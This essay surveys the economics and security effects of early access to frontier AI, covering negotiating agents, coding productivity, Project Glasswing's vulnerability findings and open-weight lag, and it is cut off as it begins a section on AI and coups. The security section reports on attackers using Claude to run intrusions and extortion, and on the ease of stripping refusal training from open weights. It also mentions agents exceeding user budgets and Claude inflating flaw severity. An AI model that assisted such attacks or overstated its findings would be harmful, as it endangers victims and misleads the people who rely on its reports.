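Frontier developers get their own models first. Anthropic's staff must have had Mythos Preview before the partners in Project Glasswing. Developers mostly keep secret how long they have a model to themselves. They also do not pay the retail price for their own models, though every agent they run uses computing power they could have sold to customers.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers. At Anthropic, agents' total working hours passed those of employees in March 2026, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026). Around that time, only 17 to 20 per cent of American businesses had used any AI in the previous two weeks, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By August, the agents that Anthropic's employees directed were working six hours for every hour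 employees worked, not counting agents that ran entirely on their own.

Wallstreetcn also reports that the number of code changes per engineer rose fivefold in six months. Changes vary in size and value, so this does not mean that each engineer became five times as useful. Wilmers and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, find that the same employees produced more as they took up new AI tools, and that the company closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Anthropic sells these tools, and a company that makes agents is probably unusually good at using them. The gains have not helped everyone who wants to work there. The junior share of technical hires fell from 27 per cent in early 2025 to 9 per cent in 2026, although the company was growing fast.

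### Falling prices and open-weight models

Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens when it went on sale on 9 June 2026. On 23 October, 136 days later, Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro for $2 per million input tokens, a fifth of the price. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than Fable 5 on the index that Raschka uses. The saving on a finished task could be larger or smaller, because some models use many more tokens than others to do the same work.

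Cheap agents for consumers are also spreading. OpenAI's $20 Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. Meta's agent, Muse, had more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Sharp and colleagues think such agents could become good enough for most purposes even if the best ones stay ahead, because many tasks gain little from extra intelligence.

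Open-weight models limit how long a closed model can be the only one of its kind. By Raschka's method, the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind closed models in early December 2026. It scores 337 on the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which allows comparisons between models from different years. The first closed model on public sale to score at least 337 was Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September.

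The lag also depends on whether users need to run the model on their own machines. People could pay Moonshot for access to Kimi from 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out, but those who wanted to run it themselves had to wait for the weights until 4 November.

Estimates of how far open models lag vary with the method of measurement. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in July 2024, 71 days after GPT-4o went on sale. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which averages four tests, finds that no open model matched GPT-4o until that December. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, where developers cannot see the questions. This suggests that public tests somewhat overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because some developers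 train for them.

None of these estimates includes the time when a developer had a closed model to itself, and Raschka's also leaves out the computing power needed to run an open one. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.5 terabytes, almost a hundred times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Most people will therefore have to rent an open model from a company with the right machines. They still benefit from the open weights, because several companies can offer the same model and compete on price.

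### Compared with presses and telegraphs

Exclusive access to the best AI models has lasted for weeks or months. The Blanc brothers kept their lead for about two years, the Philadelphia broker for five and Gutenberg's circle for about ten, and some cities had a press decades before others. AI prices have also fallen faster than the prices of books and telegrams did. Book prices took half a century to fall by two thirds, and the price of a transatlantic telegram took 22 years to fall to a twentieth of its original level. Anyone with an internet connection and a credit card can use a new model on the day it goes on sale, whereas a printer had to travel to a new city with skills and metal type.

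But rivals are taking much longer to start using AI they can already buy. Nearly four years after ChatGPT's launch, three quarters of American businesses had not used AI in the previous two weeks. In 1500, fifty years after Gutenberg began, 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities had no press. Those cities mainly lacked people who could print, whereas a firm without AI agents today can usually buy one the same day.

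A firm that starts late gets a better and cheaper model than the early adopters began with, but it lacks their experience, which Axios describes as hundreds of hours of trial and error. Some of that experience goes out of date with each new model.

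## What a better AI agent wins for its user: evidence from 2023 to 2026

The first large studies of generative AI at work suggested that it would narrow the gap between strong and weak workers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,179 customer support workers whose employer gave them, at different times, an AI tool that suggested replies to customers. Workers with the tool resolved 14 per cent more problems per hour on average, but novices and low-skilled workers resolved 34 per cent more. A later version of the paper puts the average gain at 15 per cent. The most skilled workers got slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

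This is likely because the tool had learned from past chats, including those of the best workers. It passed their methods on to beginners, while experts mostly got suggestions they could have thought of themselves. Suppose a beginner solves two problems an hour and an expert solves three. If the tool makes the beginner 34 per cent faster and does nothing for the expert, the expert's lead shrinks from 50 per cent to 12 per cent.

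Other early studies found much the same. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that AI saved people, especially the less skilled, a lot of time on professional writing, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* describes a similar pattern among consultants at Boston Consulting Group. In field experiments at three large companies, 4,867 software developers completed 26 per cent more tasks with an AI coding assistant (*From Determinism to Delegation*, 2026). MIT Sloan reports that the less experienced developers were more likely to use the assistant and gained more from it.

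### Why agents may favour experienced users

A support worker with a suggestion tool still runs the conversation, and the tool fills gaps in what the worker knows. An agent does nearly all of the task itself, while its user decides what to ask for, divides a big job into parts and judges the result. Experienced people tend to be better at all three, and a beginner may not spot a mistake in work they could not have done themselves.

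The evidence for this comes mostly from programming. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied people who used the agent in Cursor, a coding tool. Developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6 per cent more often, after controlling for role, sector and seniority, according to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* By contrast, less experienced developers accept more code from autocomplete tools, which suggest the next few lines. Experienced developers were also more likely to ask the agent for a plan or an explanation before any code (LeadDev).

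Experienced developers may have accepted more code because they wrote better instructions or because they checked the results less carefully, so accepting more code doesn't show that they got more done. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) interprets Anthropic's usage data in a similar way to Sarkar, with experienced engineers pulling ahead and newcomers doing worse when they let agents do the work, but it calls this only an emerging pattern.

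Experience can also make AI less useful. METR, a group that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers on software projects they already knew well. They took 19 per cent longer with the AI tools of early 2025, although they had expected to be 20 to 24 per cent faster. The sample is tiny and the tools are out of date, so the trial is weak evidence about agents in late 2026, but it is better evidence that people can misjudge whether AI is helping them.

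### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment the company ran in December 2025, in which 69 of its employees in San Francisco traded their belongings through Claude agents. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Everyone got $100 to spend. The agents then advertised items, haggled and closed deals in the company's messaging system without consulting the employees.

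Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and the participants exchanged the goods afterwards. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants learned which market was real and how the markets differed only after answering a survey.

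| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. By the usual cut-off of 0.05, the first three results are statistically significant and the last two are not.

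The median item sold for $12, so a difference of $2.50 was large relative to the price, though still a small amount of money. In the real market, people made an average of 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases each, so a participant who got Haiku's prices on all of them would have been about $14 worse off. Some items had much larger gaps. The same broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

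Participants did not seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that could easily be chance. The bond traders in Bordeaux who dealt with the Blanc brothers also had no way of telling that the brothers had an advantage.

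Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices.

The participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which made the agents, and they were trading with colleagues. At least one asked Claude to be nice. Random assignment still makes the comparison between Opus and Haiku fairly trustworthy, but the gap could be larger or smaller among strangers with more at stake. Only 52 of the 69 participants finished the survey. The price estimates cover only items that sold, and Anthropic warns that they may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it charges more for Opus than for Haiku.

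### Bargaining between unequal agents

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had already found a similar gap in a simulation. Agents running on nine different models bargained over electronics, vehicles and real estate listed at real retail prices. Only the seller had an estimate of the wholesale cost. When both sides used the strong model DeepSeek-R1, neither had an advantage. Compared with those deals, sellers with weaker models got 9.5 per cent less and buyers with weaker models paid about 2 per cent more.

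The 9.5 per cent that Zhu and colleagues describe as lost earnings is a fall in the sale price, so profits must have fallen by a larger percentage. If an item costs the seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a price 9.5 per cent lower cuts the profit by nearly half, from $20 to $10.50. The percentages also depend heavily on the most expensive items, because the average payment was about $1.4 million.

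Weak agents sometimes ignored their instructions too. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its user's budget in about 12 per cent of cases. Some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget early and then paid more than the retail price.

Bargaining over a price can only move money from one side to the other. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, used a game in which a buyer and a seller also had to agree on a quantity of goods, and a badly chosen quantity reduced the total gain they could share. Only the buyer knew how strong demand was. Over 9,840 negotiations, the strongest models captured 98.9 per cent of the possible gains and the weakest group 91 per cent. The weakest group also agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest models never did.

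Between two competent models, however, the better one gained mostly at the other's expense. Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 got 64.8 per cent of the gains as the seller and 52.3 per cent as the buyer, an average of about 59 per cent. These unequal pairs created about as much total value as pairs of identical models. Out of every $100 of possible gains, two equal agents would therefore average about $48 each, while GPT-5.2 would average $57 and GPT-5-mini $40. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's extra $9 would come out of GPT-5-mini's share.

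Model strength predicted results less well when the agents came from different companies. Alibaba's best model in the test, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to the best models of OpenAI and Google. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 67 per cent as a buyer and 48 per cent as a seller. Liang and Xu cannot say what in the companies' training causes these differences. A firm that wants a negotiating agent should probably test several at negotiation instead of just buying the one with the highest general score.

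Telling each side's agent how patient to be affected the split more than the choice of model did. But patience, model strength and the other factors in the main comparison explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in the split, so a user could not have predicted the result of any one negotiation very well.

Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), had each participant write instructions for two AI agents, one buying a used car and one selling it. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, which left $4,000 to divide. Everyone had the same goal and could test their instructions as often as they liked, but the results still varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17 per cent of the variation, although the agents had no information about those characteristics.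 Switching to a better model made little difference.

This seems to contradict Project Deal, where the model mattered and instructions to bargain hard did not. Differences between the set-ups may explain this. Participants in Anthropic's project answered an interviewer's questions, so they had less opportunity to write good or bad instructions. Their agents also had to find partners for more than 500 items, so a better model had more ways to outperform a weaker one. The agents in the car sale had one car, one partner and two fixed outside prices.

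The results are most consistent for models from the same company. Zhu and colleagues, Anthropic, and Liang and Xu all find that the stronger of two such models usually gets its user the better deal. The most capable model is a less reliable choice when the models come from different companies or when users write their own instructions.

Businesses that compete for a customer's attention have less protection than an agent in a negotiation, which can at least refuse a bad offer. In the simulated markets of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), customers' agents were so inclined to accept the first offer they received that a quick reply gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of better quality. This resembles latency arbitrage, in which the fastest trader takes all the profit. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues worry that it could lead to "high-frequency negotiation",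 with people paying for ever faster agents. A simple fix may be for customers to tell their agents to wait a minute and compare all the offers, much as a batch auction does.

### When both sides upgrade

The prices in Project Deal show that little of the bargaining advantage would remain if everyone had the better model. An Opus seller raised the price of an item by $2.68, and an Opus buyer lowered it by $2.45. If both sides switched from Haiku to Opus, the price should rise by only about 23 cents, and both would be paying for a more expensive model. High-frequency traders were in much the same position after they all bought faster equipment.

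The two extra deals per Opus user are harder to classify. A deal that would not otherwise have happened creates new value, since it presumably leaves both sides better off. But there was only one of most items, so if an Opus agent bought a snowboard before a Haiku agent could reply, the Opus user gained a deal that the Haiku user lost. Anthropic's estimate compares people within the mixed markets, so it cannot distinguish new deals from those taken from Haiku users.

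Better agents did create value by avoiding mistakes. In Liang and Xu's game, going from the weakest group of models to the strongest added about 8 per cent of the possible gains, and neither side had to lose. So the first improvement over a poor agent may benefit everyone, while later improvements mostly affect who gets the larger share.

### What firms got from coding agents

In programming, agents clearly produced something new without any competitor having to lose anything. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of the software Bun to the programming language Rust in 11 days. But the job was unusually suitable for an agent, because the old program showed what the new one had to do. Anthropic had also bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner probably had better access to Claude than most programmers.

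*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* covers more typical cases. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare those who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. With autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together, developers recorded 180 per cent more code changes, but the number of projects rose by only 50 per cent. MIT Sloan attributes the difference to later stages, such as reviewing changes and launching apps, that still depend on people.

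Whole organisations gained too. Sarkar compared 24 organisations that had access to Cursor with 8 that did not. After Cursor's agent became the standard way to generate code, the first group added 39 per cent more finished pieces of code to their products each week, and did not have to undo noticeably more of them in the next six months.

None of this shows whether the firms made more money. In the survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 80 per cent of firms said AI had not affected their productivity or employment over the previous three years. Firms that used AI also tended to be younger and more productive, so simply comparing their profits with those of other firms would exaggerate the effect of AI.

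Even a firm that does produce more may end up on Cochrane's treadmill, because customers will expect more features for the same price once every software company can write code this quickly.

### Young workers

Early studies suggested that AI would make beginners more valuable, but employers can also give agents the work beginners would have done. In August 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported that AI had caused no widespread loss of jobs, but that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

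Brynjolfsson also co-wrote the customer support study, and the two results are compatible. The support study measured people who already had jobs. Suppose a firm needs 100 beginners to answer its customers, and AI makes each of them 34 per cent more productive. The firm now needs only 75. Those who stay are better at their jobs, but the other 25 have to look for other work unless cheaper support brings in enough new business to employ them.

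It is hard to be sure AI caused the gap. Many of the most exposed jobs are in software, where companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. Young people are usually the first to suffer when a firm stops hiring. The falling share of juniors among Anthropic's own recruits is more suggestive, since the company was growing fast at the time, but it is one unusual employer.

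If AI is the cause, some of the early adopters' savings come at the expense of people who never got hired. This might also hurt the firms later. Brookings warns that AI could remove the conditions in which a generation builds expertise, and experienced people seem to get the most out of agents.

### Will agents favour large firms?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI will lead to larger and more centralised firms. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could run an economy well, because much useful knowledge is local and hard to put into words. A café manager, for example, knows what the neighbours like to eat. If only the manager can use this knowledge, it is better for the manager to own the café, since an owner has more reason to keep learning.

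AI could weaken this argument in two ways. It can turn local knowledge into data that head office can copy, and it lets head office deal with much more information at once. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put this into a model. Once head office can copy the managers' knowledge, it is better for head office to own all the cafés if

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

Here N is the number of cafés and K is the number head office can keep track of. The base value of a manager's extra effort is what it is worth in partnership with head office but without coordination. Coordination by head office multiplies that value by λ. A manager working alone would get a fraction α of the base value.

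If the head office of a 100-café chain can keep track of only 50 cafés, and α is 0.1, coordination has to make effort more than 2.2 times as valuable before central ownership is sure to be better. If AI lets head office keep track of all 100, the threshold falls to 1.1 times. The formula assumes that all the cafés are alike, and central ownership can sometimes be better even below these thresholds.

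The evidence in the chapter comes mostly from older technology. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its head office to direct when each shop mixed dough and handed out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each one would stock. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Computers were not the only reason, but firms that invested heavily in them grew, more in sales than in staff.

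Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local, because AI still does badly in rare situations with little data and people on the spot can react faster when conditions change suddenly. They expect such cases to become a smaller part of the economy as AI improves, but this is a forecast about AI that cannot be derived from their model.

### Or will they help newcomers?

Agents might instead weaken the companies that stand between buyers and sellers. People use online marketplaces partly because checking hundreds of shops would take too long. If an agent can check them all in a minute, a new shop can reach customers without paying a marketplace. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to make searching, negotiating and buying much cheaper. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, add that agents could make it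 easier to switch between services. Agents could also give ordinary people the sort of help that the rich get from lawyers and brokers.

This only works if marketplaces let agents in, and many do not want to. Amazon's terms of service restrict automated access, and a manager at the social network X threatened to ban users who tried it. Amazon also sued the AI company Perplexity and won a preliminary injunction. According to Pattison and colleagues, the case points towards a rule that an agent needs permission from the platform as well as from its user. Platforms have some good reasons to object, since automated visitors can overload a site and copy its content. But if the rule is established, a marketplace will be able to block agents that would send its customers elsewhere.

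Even if agents can access any website, the companies that supply them could become the new intermediaries. A company that supplied most people's shopping agents could charge shops for recommendations, much as search engines charge for advertisements. Customers would be better protected if they could easily switch agents.

The two arguments are partly about different things, since Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model is about who makes decisions inside a firm and the case for newcomers is about how customers find firms. A café chain could run every branch from head office and still lose customers whose agents found them a new café. The telegraph similarly opened local markets to outside competition and made large companies easier to run.

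So far there is more evidence for the advantages of size, though most of it predates AI agents. The best sign of new competition is in software, where newcomers need little besides a computer and an agent. MIT Sloan reports a broad increase in new apps across four popular app stores since early 2025. It is too early to know how many of their developers will earn a living from them, because each new app also has more competitors.

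## Early access to AI and computer security, 2025 to 2026

Finding security flaws in software helps both defenders, who can report them for repair, and attackers, who can use them to break in. AI models have quickly become good at it. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), models found under 20 per cent of the flaws in an academic test called CyberGym at the start of 2025, and over 85 per cent in 2026. It matters a great deal whether defenders or attackers get a good model first, because a repaired flaw stays repaired, whereas an agent that haggles well loses its advantage once the other side has one too.

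### Why better tools can help attackers first

The offence-defence balance compares what an attacker and a defender have to spend to win. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model how this balance changes in ground invasions and cyberattacks as both sides invest more. They use contest functions, which include Tullock's formula. In both models, extra investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

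In a simple example, a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have the same probability p of finding any given flaw. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which is 100 × p × (1 − p) on average.

| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
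| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 |

When both sides search badly, the defender misses nearly everything the attacker finds, so better tools for both help the attacker until p, each side's chance of finding a given flaw, reaches a half. Beyond that point, they help the defender. According to the argument in War on the Rocks, the defender eventually finds every flaw and leaves nothing to exploit, but that can be a long way off. Even when p is 99 per cent, there is a 63 per cent chance that the attacker is left with at least one usable flaw, which may be enough.

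If only defenders have the better tool, they might find 90 per cent of the flaws while attackers find 50 per cent. Attackers could then use 5 of every 100 flaws, provided defenders repair all they find. If only attackers have the better tool and the percentages are reversed, they could use 45. Attackers could also use about 45 if defenders had the better tool but repaired only a tenth of the flaws they found.

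The argument depends on some assumptions that may not hold. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the number of flaws is finite only for a fixed system, and that companies have to invest in defence. Real programs keep changing, and new code brings new flaws. Many organisations also run old software and spend little on security, so they could stay in the phase that favours attackers long after Apple or Google has left it. My example also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently.

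 Two sides using the same model would probably find many of the same ones, which makes going first more valuable.

### Giving defenders a head start

Project Glasswing was an attempt to give defenders the better tool first. By Anthropic's count, the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. OpenAI's similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives approved security workers models with fewer restrictions. In October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing with its verification programme into three tiers of access (Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

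The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, had argued for such schemes in 2025, calling them "differential access". It proposed that developers promote low-risk security tools to defenders, manage access to riskier ones, and limit the most dangerous to a few vetted users. The programmer Simon Willison, who does not work for Anthropic, also thought the restriction on Mythos sounded necessary, to give the software industry time to prepare.

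One objection to these schemes is that they let AI companies decide who gets protection. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, all of them American. Four of them, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. That doesn't prove favouritism, because any sensible list would include them. A repair to Windows also protects people outside the scheme, but it doesn't fix software written only for one hospital in another country.

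### How long the head start lasts

Attackers may not be able to get an unrestricted closed model, but anyone can download an open-weight one. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed models is therefore a rough measure of how long defenders have before attackers get similar capabilities. Barry estimates this lag at six to seven months in cybersecurity, based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

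Britain's AI Security Institute measured a slightly shorter lag for an earlier model, GLM-5.2. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The second result is weaker evidence because the institute tested fewer networks than tasks, and nobody was defending the networks. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months, so defenders seem to be getting less time. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, also rates the model's cyber skills as similar to those of a closed model released four months earlier.

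Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview had "now arrived" by 29 September 2026, less than six months after Glasswing launched. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their timing roughly agrees with Barry's.

### How many flaws got fixed

The best public record of repairs covers open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Anthropic scans this software with Claude, reports flaws to the maintainers and publishes a running count. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserves the figures for May.

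| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Flaws patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The security company VulnCheck reached a lower figure from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that maintainers had received, which puts the share fixed at about 4 per cent. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the two sources and finds that only 217 of the 629 patched flaws have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered Anthropic's report.

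The higher figure is probably the better guide to repairs, and it also changes the trend. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between early September and November, but the count of patched flaws rose by 208, from 421 to 629. VulnCheck also treats a jump in duplicates, from 2 to about 1,670, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines duplicates as cases where Claude found the same flaw twice. VulnCheck sells data on security flaws and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is a neutral judge of the project.

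Still, 12 per cent is low, and the head start was nearly over. If maintainers fix a constant share r of the open flaws each month, a share (1 − r)^t of the original flaws is still open after t months. Fixing 90 per cent within 6.5 months, the middle of Barry's range, requires (1 − r)^6.5 = 0.1, so r must be about 30 per cent. The table adds the four-month lag from the British institute's short tasks.

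| Share of flaws to fix in time | Monthly repair rate needed with a 6.5-month lag | Monthly repair rate needed with a 4-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 30% | 44% |
| 99% | 51% | 68% |

Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers fixed about 99 flaws a month, or about 3 per cent of the roughly 3,000 open on average. At that rate, they would fix a fifth of the flaws in 6.5 months. To fix half in that time, they would have to work three times as fast, and to fix 90 per cent, nine times as fast. The rate may rise, because many of the reports were recent and patches take time.

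Large companies appear to fix flaws much faster than open-source projects, though the ledger does not include repairs to their own products. According to Anthropic, one release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These firms have paid engineers who can check a report and repair the code, while many open-source projects have only a few volunteers and so benefit less from the same discoveries.

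### Why repairs are slow

Claude had found 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November, but outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them, judging 94 per cent of those to be real. Anthropic says this human checking is the bottleneck. In October it began letting maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves, and it has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that asked for every finding.

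This moves much of the work to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used program curl, reviewed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not security flaws. Six were real but minor, and nine still needed assessment. Claude also tends to overstate the severity of flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. If half the reports marked urgent are not, maintainers will take longer to reach the ones that are.

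AI can also write patches, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview for this. But when Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic to repair six serious, complicated flaws, they got few complete repairs. Some patches fixed only part of the flaw, and others changed how the program behaved. The sample was small and difficult, and the models are no longer the newest. Mierczuk and colleagues still think AI is useful for this work if engineers who know the code supervise it.

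A patch protects only the people who install it. Releasing it can put everyone else at greater risk, because the change to the code shows attackers where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) finds that an open-weight model can use this information to exploit the flaw before users receive the update. Defenders therefore need to shorten both the time it takes to produce a patch and the time between its release and installation.

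### Most flaws never lead to an attack

VulnCheck has tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic found, and knows of attackers using only two of them. At that rate, attackers would use about 20 of the 4,458 reported flaws that were still open on 2 November. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity told Open Source Security (2026) that the number of recorded flaws has risen sharply in 2026, but the number that attackers use has not grown from year to year.

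So defenders may need to fix only the few flaws that attackers would use, rather than 90 per cent of all flaws, but it is hard to know in advance which those are. The low number of attacks may also partly reflect successful defence, since many catalogued flaws already have a patch. Even 20 flaws could cause great harm if they were in programs that millions of people run.

### Who used AI to attack

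Most public evidence about how attackers use AI comes from the companies whose models they used. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using OpenAI's models, mostly for routine work such as research and translation. In January 2025 Google reported that state-backed groups from more than 20 countries were using its Gemini models in similar ways. The groups worked faster, but Google saw no sign that they had gained new abilities.

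In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, although Claude sometimes reported discoveries that were false or already public. Some outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check its account.

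Criminals were also using agents by then. One of them used Claude to run an extortion scheme that would probably once have taken a team. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that this person had stolen data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, and had demanded ransoms, the largest over $500,000.

People with little skill have also reportedly used AI to commit computer crimes. Anthropic found that someone in Britain was selling ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have written it without AI. In February 2026 Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking criminal or small group with limited abilities had used AI to get into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. The attackers usually gave up on well-defended systems and looked for easier ones.

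Weak attackers therefore seem to have gained the most compared with what they could do before, as novices did in the customer support study. But strong attackers still carried out the most ambitious operations. A state has people who can choose valuable targets, notice when a model is wrong and make use of what they steal, and North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts show how much such skills can be worth. In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had predicted that AI would make it easier for novices to start, but that the most sophisticated uses would stay with groups that had money, expertise and good data.

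This evidence probably misses the most careful attackers. A developer can monitor only its own customers, and a competent intelligence agency can run an open-weight model on its own computers. All of these cases also predate Mythos Preview, so they are weak evidence of what attackers can do with models of that strength.

### Removing attack material from training

Developers of open-weight models cannot choose their users once the weights are public, but they can delay the release or weaken the model. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent.

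The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 per cent. Moonshot therefore gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth. Kimi K3 was already strong by mid-2026 standards, since CAISI found that it outperformed GLM-5.2.

Removing the material from the training data may have a more lasting effect than training a model to refuse harmful requests. The British institute notes that people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. To restore missing knowledge, they would have to collect the material and train the model on it. Removal also means that nobody has to decide which defenders deserve access, but all of them get a model that is somewhat worse at finding flaws.

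The delay is probably short. Moonshot's models gained 48 points on the test in about three months, even without the removed material. At that pace, gaining 9.5 points takes less than three weeks.

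## Early access to AI and political stability, 2025 to 2026

A frontier developer can have its best model to itself for weeks or months. That may be long enough to do great damage in computer security, but it is less obvious how such a lead could change who runs a country. Writers on AI have mainly worried that a small group might use AI to seize power, that ordinary people might slowly lose the leverage that makes governments listen to them, or that people who got rich from AI might buy the rules they want.

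### Coups that need fewer people

Anyone who wants to take over a state by force needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the government running, and most of the public to go along. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, and one commander later testified that he had ignored an order to drag lawmakers out. Lawmakers voted against martial law within hours.

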